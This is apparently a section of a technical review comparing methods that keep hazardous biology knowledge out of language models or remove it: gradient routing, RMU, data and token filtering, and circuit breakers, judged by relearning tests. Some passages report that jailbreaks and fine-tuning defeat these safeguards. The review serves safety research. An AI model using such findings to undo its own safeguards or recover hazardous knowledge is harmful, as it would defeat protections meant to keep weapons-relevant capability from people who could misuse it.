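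The difference affects the rest of the network. Suppose an earlier layer produces u = 1, an ordinary unit computes r = 2u, a reserved unit computes f = u, and the output is 3r + f = 7. If the loss rises by 1 for each unit of output, its gradient with respect to u is 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. Blocking the gradient at r leaves only the path through f, so the earlier layer receives a gradient of 1 instead of 7. The weight of 3 that connects r to the output still changes, because its gradient doesn't pass through r, so some of the target subject can leak into the ordinary weights. SGTM sends back the full gradient of 7 but doesn't update the weights 2 and 3.

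In Shilov and colleagues' comparison, the original method was also far less efficient. It ended training with roughly the same losses that a model trained on filtered text had reached a fifth of the way through.

Cloud and colleagues found that routing the gradients for a few words to one part of a model can capture a wider subject there. In a model with 303 million parameters, they routed the gradients for the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they hadn't routed. They call this absorption, and their explanation is that once the reserved part has learned something useful, it also helps to predict related text that nobody labelled, so the rest of the network gets a weaker training signal to learn the same thing.

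Deletion was much less selective in a larger model with 0.7 billion parameters, where training routed 20 words such as "virus" and "genome" to reserved units. Deleting the units initially raised the loss by 1.69 nats on biology papers and by 1.94 on general text. After a short round of training on general text to repair the damage, and retraining on two biology documents, the loss was still 0.18 nats above its original level on biology papers and 0.03 above on general text.

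*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied the method to models with up to 32 billion parameters. Those experiments routed gradients into adapters attached to a frozen, pretrained model, so they don't show whether separation during pretraining works at that size.

### RMU disrupts a finished model's activations

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) changes a model that has already learned the subject. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU and a benchmark of 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions are a proxy for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

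*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes the usual form of RMU. At one layer, training pushes the activations for target text towards a random vector and holds the activations for other text where they were:

loss = ‖new h − c·u‖² on target text + α × ‖new h − old h‖² on other text

Here u is a random vector of length one, c sets the random target's distance from the origin, and α sets how strongly the loss penalizes changes in activations on other text. Shilov and colleagues used c = 20 and α = 100. If u = (0.6, 0.8), the target is (12, 16). An activation of (2, 1) on target text then adds 10² + 15² = 325 to the loss, so training moves it strongly toward the target. On other text, a drift from (2, 1) to (2, 1.1) adds 100 × 0.1² = 1.

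In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) argue mathematically that this push makes the model less confident about its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found that RMU is less effective in the middle and later layers.

In one version of their paper, Li and colleagues call the method CUT and use a meaningful direction instead of a random one, the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at" a topic and "You are an expert at" it. On Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, CUT reduced the score on the biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 percent and on the cybersecurity questions from 42.9 to 24.9 percent, where guessing scores 25 percent. MMLU fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent overall, but scores on its virology and computer security sections fell sharply. Linear probes recovered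 the answers only slightly better than chance, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that CUT had done more than hide the knowledge.

A low exam score is poor evidence that knowledge has been removed from a model's weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirected activations in Zephyr-7B while it ran and left all of its weights unchanged. The model's cybersecurity score fell from 43.1 to 26.5 percent, and its MMLU score fell by less than a point. These results look much like CUT's, but the weights still held all of the knowledge. Relearning tests are useful because they can detect remaining knowledge that the exam misses.

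### The Wikipedia biology experiment

Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology, the topic of 3.7 percent of the text. They compared SGTM with two kinds of data filtering. The weak filter removed articles that Wikipedia's classifier had labelled as biology. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. They applied RMU to a model trained on all the data.

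They then trained each model on text that was half biology and half other subjects, until its loss on biology was as low as the unfiltered model's.

| Method | Further training steps | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filtering | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filtering | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The SGTM model needed seven times as much biology text as the RMU model to catch up. The dataset contains about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7 percent of 3.7 billion). The SGTM model needed about two-thirds of that amount, and the RMU model less than a tenth. RMU had evidently left in place most of what the model needed.

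SGTM did no better than strict filtering on this test, but it retained more knowledge of subjects close to biology. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues fitted a curve relating loss to computation for ordinary models, then calculated how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss.

| Subject | Weak filtering | Strict filtering | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
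| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

Higher figures are better in the first row and worse in the other two. SGTM removed slightly more biology than the strict filter did and kept much more of the neighbouring subjects. It did worse than an ordinary model on general knowledge, where the ordinary model would have matched it with about 5 percent less computation (6 percent elsewhere in the paper). Filtered models did better than the ordinary model on general knowledge because they spent the same training budget on more of that text. Choosing SGTM over filtering therefore means losing more general knowledge than the 5 percent figure suggests.

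A model that is worse at everything might also relearn biology more slowly, which would make SGTM look more durable than it is. In an appendix, Shilov and colleagues tested this by comparing SGTM with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that were as bad at general knowledge as the finished SGTM model. SGTM took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model, and it led the strictly filtered one for roughly the first 100 steps. General degradation doesn't explain why SGTM held up about as well as filtering, though its small lead over the weak filter disappeared in this comparison. SGTM's biology loss fell faster than the weakly filtered model's at first, and Shilov and colleagues infer that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

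All of these results use loss as a stand-in for ability, because models this small do too badly on WMDP for its scores to mean much. But if deletion made a few biological terms almost impossible for the model to produce, average loss would rise sharply even if the model still knew most of the subject. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this by fitting a separate adjustment for each token in the vocabulary before measuring loss, and found that the increase was spread widely across biology text. That makes real removal more likely, but it doesn't show that the model would fail at a practical task.

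SGTM could in principle give a developer two models from one training run, a full version for vetted biologists and a reduced one for everyone else. But the developer has to trade the quality of the full version against how thoroughly biology is removed from the reduced one. The settings that removed biology best also kept the full version from learning it properly, with a penalty of 85 percent before deletion. Looser masking cut this to 30 percent, and the penalty after deletion was then 88 percent.

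### When the labels miss some of the text

The strongest argument for SGTM over filtering is that nobody can label a huge training set perfectly. If a filter misses a paragraph of virology in a document about farming, the model learns from it like any other text.

To measure how much gets through, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. With a fifth of it unlabelled, 144 million Spanish tokens could change any weight in the network. After deletion, the 64-million-parameter model's loss on Spanish equalled that of an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio leakage:

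965,000 / 144,000,000 = 0.0067, or about 0.7 percent

Data filtering has a leakage of 100 percent by definition, because the model learns from unlabelled text exactly as an ordinary model would. SGTM's leakage in the largest model stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent with up to 40 percent of the Spanish text unlabelled. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the models tested had only 8 to 64 million parameters. Absorption seems to explain the low leakage, since Spanish text produced relatively larger gradients in the reserved weights than in the others when no masking was applied.

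The 0.7 percent figure is a quantity of text, not the share of its Spanish that the model kept. The two differ because the first million tokens of a language usually teach far more than the hundredth million. SGTM also made the model slightly worse at English, and if the same damage raised its loss on Spanish, true leakage would be somewhat higher. Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English because the two share few words, whereas dangerous biology shares most of its vocabulary with medicine.

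Cloud and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 28-million-parameter model from which they tried to remove stories about forests. Gradient routing beat filtering whenever some forest stories lacked labels. When every story was labeled, filtering was the most robust to retraining, and routing damaged the model's other abilities in proportion to the amount of text it was applied to. Developers with excellent labels therefore have little reason to prefer gradient routing.

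### Filtering in models with billions of parameters

Filtering has been tested at a much larger scale. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about biology that could be misused. Their strongest filter searched for a list of technical terms and removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents. A gentler version had a classifier recheck some of the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

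The filtered models resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues note that 300 million tokens is still not much data, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power, since making the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000.

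A model could score 46 percent on the WMDP biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test that showed no options.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered single medical tokens, instead of whole documents, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Replacing these tokens with a blank left the largest model with the same medical loss as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

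The relearning results agree with those from Wikipedia. The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with documents filtered out needed 1.5 times as many medical tokens to recover as the same-sized RMU model, and the one trained with tokens blanked out needed 13 times as many. Larger models needed a smaller share of their original training computation to recover under every method, but the share fell fastest for RMU.

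Rathi and Radford found that blanking out tokens about a subject made a model easier to control when asked about it, though filtering might be expected to make this harder. After the same training to refuse medical questions, the model with blanked-out tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. The model with filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

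### Circuit breakers, and answers supplied in the prompt

Circuit breakers are the best-known attempt to get similar protection after pretraining. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, attached low-rank adapters to finished chat models and trained them with two representation losses:

rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity of new h and old h) on harmful text

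retain loss = ‖new h − old h‖ on other text

The first loss is zero once the new activation is at a right angle to the old one. For example, if the old activation is (3, 4), a new one of (4, −3) gives zero loss. RMU needs a random target and a well-chosen strength, whereas rerouting only requires the activation to turn away from its old direction. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with equal weight on both losses.

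In the first tests of circuit breakers, the success rate of harmful requests, averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack, fell from 38.1 to 3.8 percent on Llama-3-8B and from 76.7 to 9.8 percent on Mistral-7B. General ability barely changed. Within weeks, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) concluded that these tests may have overestimated the protection, and noted that other evaluators were getting past it with handwritten jailbreaks.

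In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, circuit breakers suppressed the biology about as well as filtering did before any further training. Their more basic weakness was that fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly made them ineffective, much as ordinary fine-tuning had undone Glass and colleagues' refusal edits. The same fine-tuning didn't change the filtered models' scores.

Circuit breakers worked better than filtering when the prompt supplied the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested the models with and without a research abstract that contained the answer. Filtered models answered well with the abstract, because filtering hadn't affected their ability to read and reason. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model largely prevented this, and the combination gave the best protection overall. But no defence held when the researchers both trained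 the models further and gave them the abstract.

Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness as filtering. This weakness matters a great deal for a model that can search the web, though someone who can find the right document could often read it without the model's help.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing toxic text from the training data did not consistently make it harder to fine-tune models into harmful behaviour. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with anything from almost any text.

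### What slower relearning shows

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) directly compares early and late removal, mostly in small networks that predict chess moves. Some networks were never trained to predict replies to check, although those replies stayed in the games they read. Others learned the skill and then lost it, either because training on it stopped or through unlearning, which in one version misdirected the skill's representation as RMU does. From the same starting level, the networks that had never trained on the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as the others needed to relearn it.

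Networks unlearned by reversing the usual training updates regained most of the skill within 12 steps of resumed ordinary training, even though that training included no replies to check and so no examples of the skill. Networks that had never trained on the skill hardly changed. This is good evidence that keeping a skill out lasts better than removing it later.

However, the networks still learned much of what the omitted examples would have taught. Marosi and Antal also trained networks on games in which no check occurred, then showed them a first check. Among the legal replies, these networks' top choice matched the player's actual move in 65 to 68 percent of games, compared with 68 to 71 percent for ordinary networks. The networks trained without checks had learned most of what makes a good reply from the rest of chess, and mainly lacked the rule that the king must get out of check.

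Relearning also took fewer tokens as the networks improved at everything else. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, Marosi and Antal removed 97 percent of the documents about the programming language Rust. The model predicted Rust terms correctly 52 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for an unfiltered model. When they restored the documents, the model closed half of that gap with 2.1 percent of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch. In another test they withheld the names of capital cities. At three successive points late in one model's training, learning the names took 15, 11 and 1.8 percent of the tokens needed from scratch. Learning a scrambled list of capitals from the last of those points took 12 times as many tokens as learning the true list, so the model had already picked up something about the real capitals from other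 text.

These results seem to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, but the amounts of further training were very different. O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens, about 0.055 percent of what their models had trained on, whereas the Rust model received up to 13 percent. A filtered model may well resist the smaller amount but not the larger.

A model's score on a withheld skill at release is a poor predictor of how much effort it will take to relearn that skill. Among Marosi and Antal's models that scored near the bottom, ranking by score put pairs in the right order of relearning effort only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) similarly warns that a model can fail a test at release and still learn the subject quickly afterwards.

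Slow relearning supports a claim about how much training it takes to recover the knowledge, such as that a model stays below a given score after a given amount of training on a named dataset. It doesn't show that the knowledge is permanently absent. The developer also can't assume the same figure applies to her next model, which may need far less text to learn the same subject.
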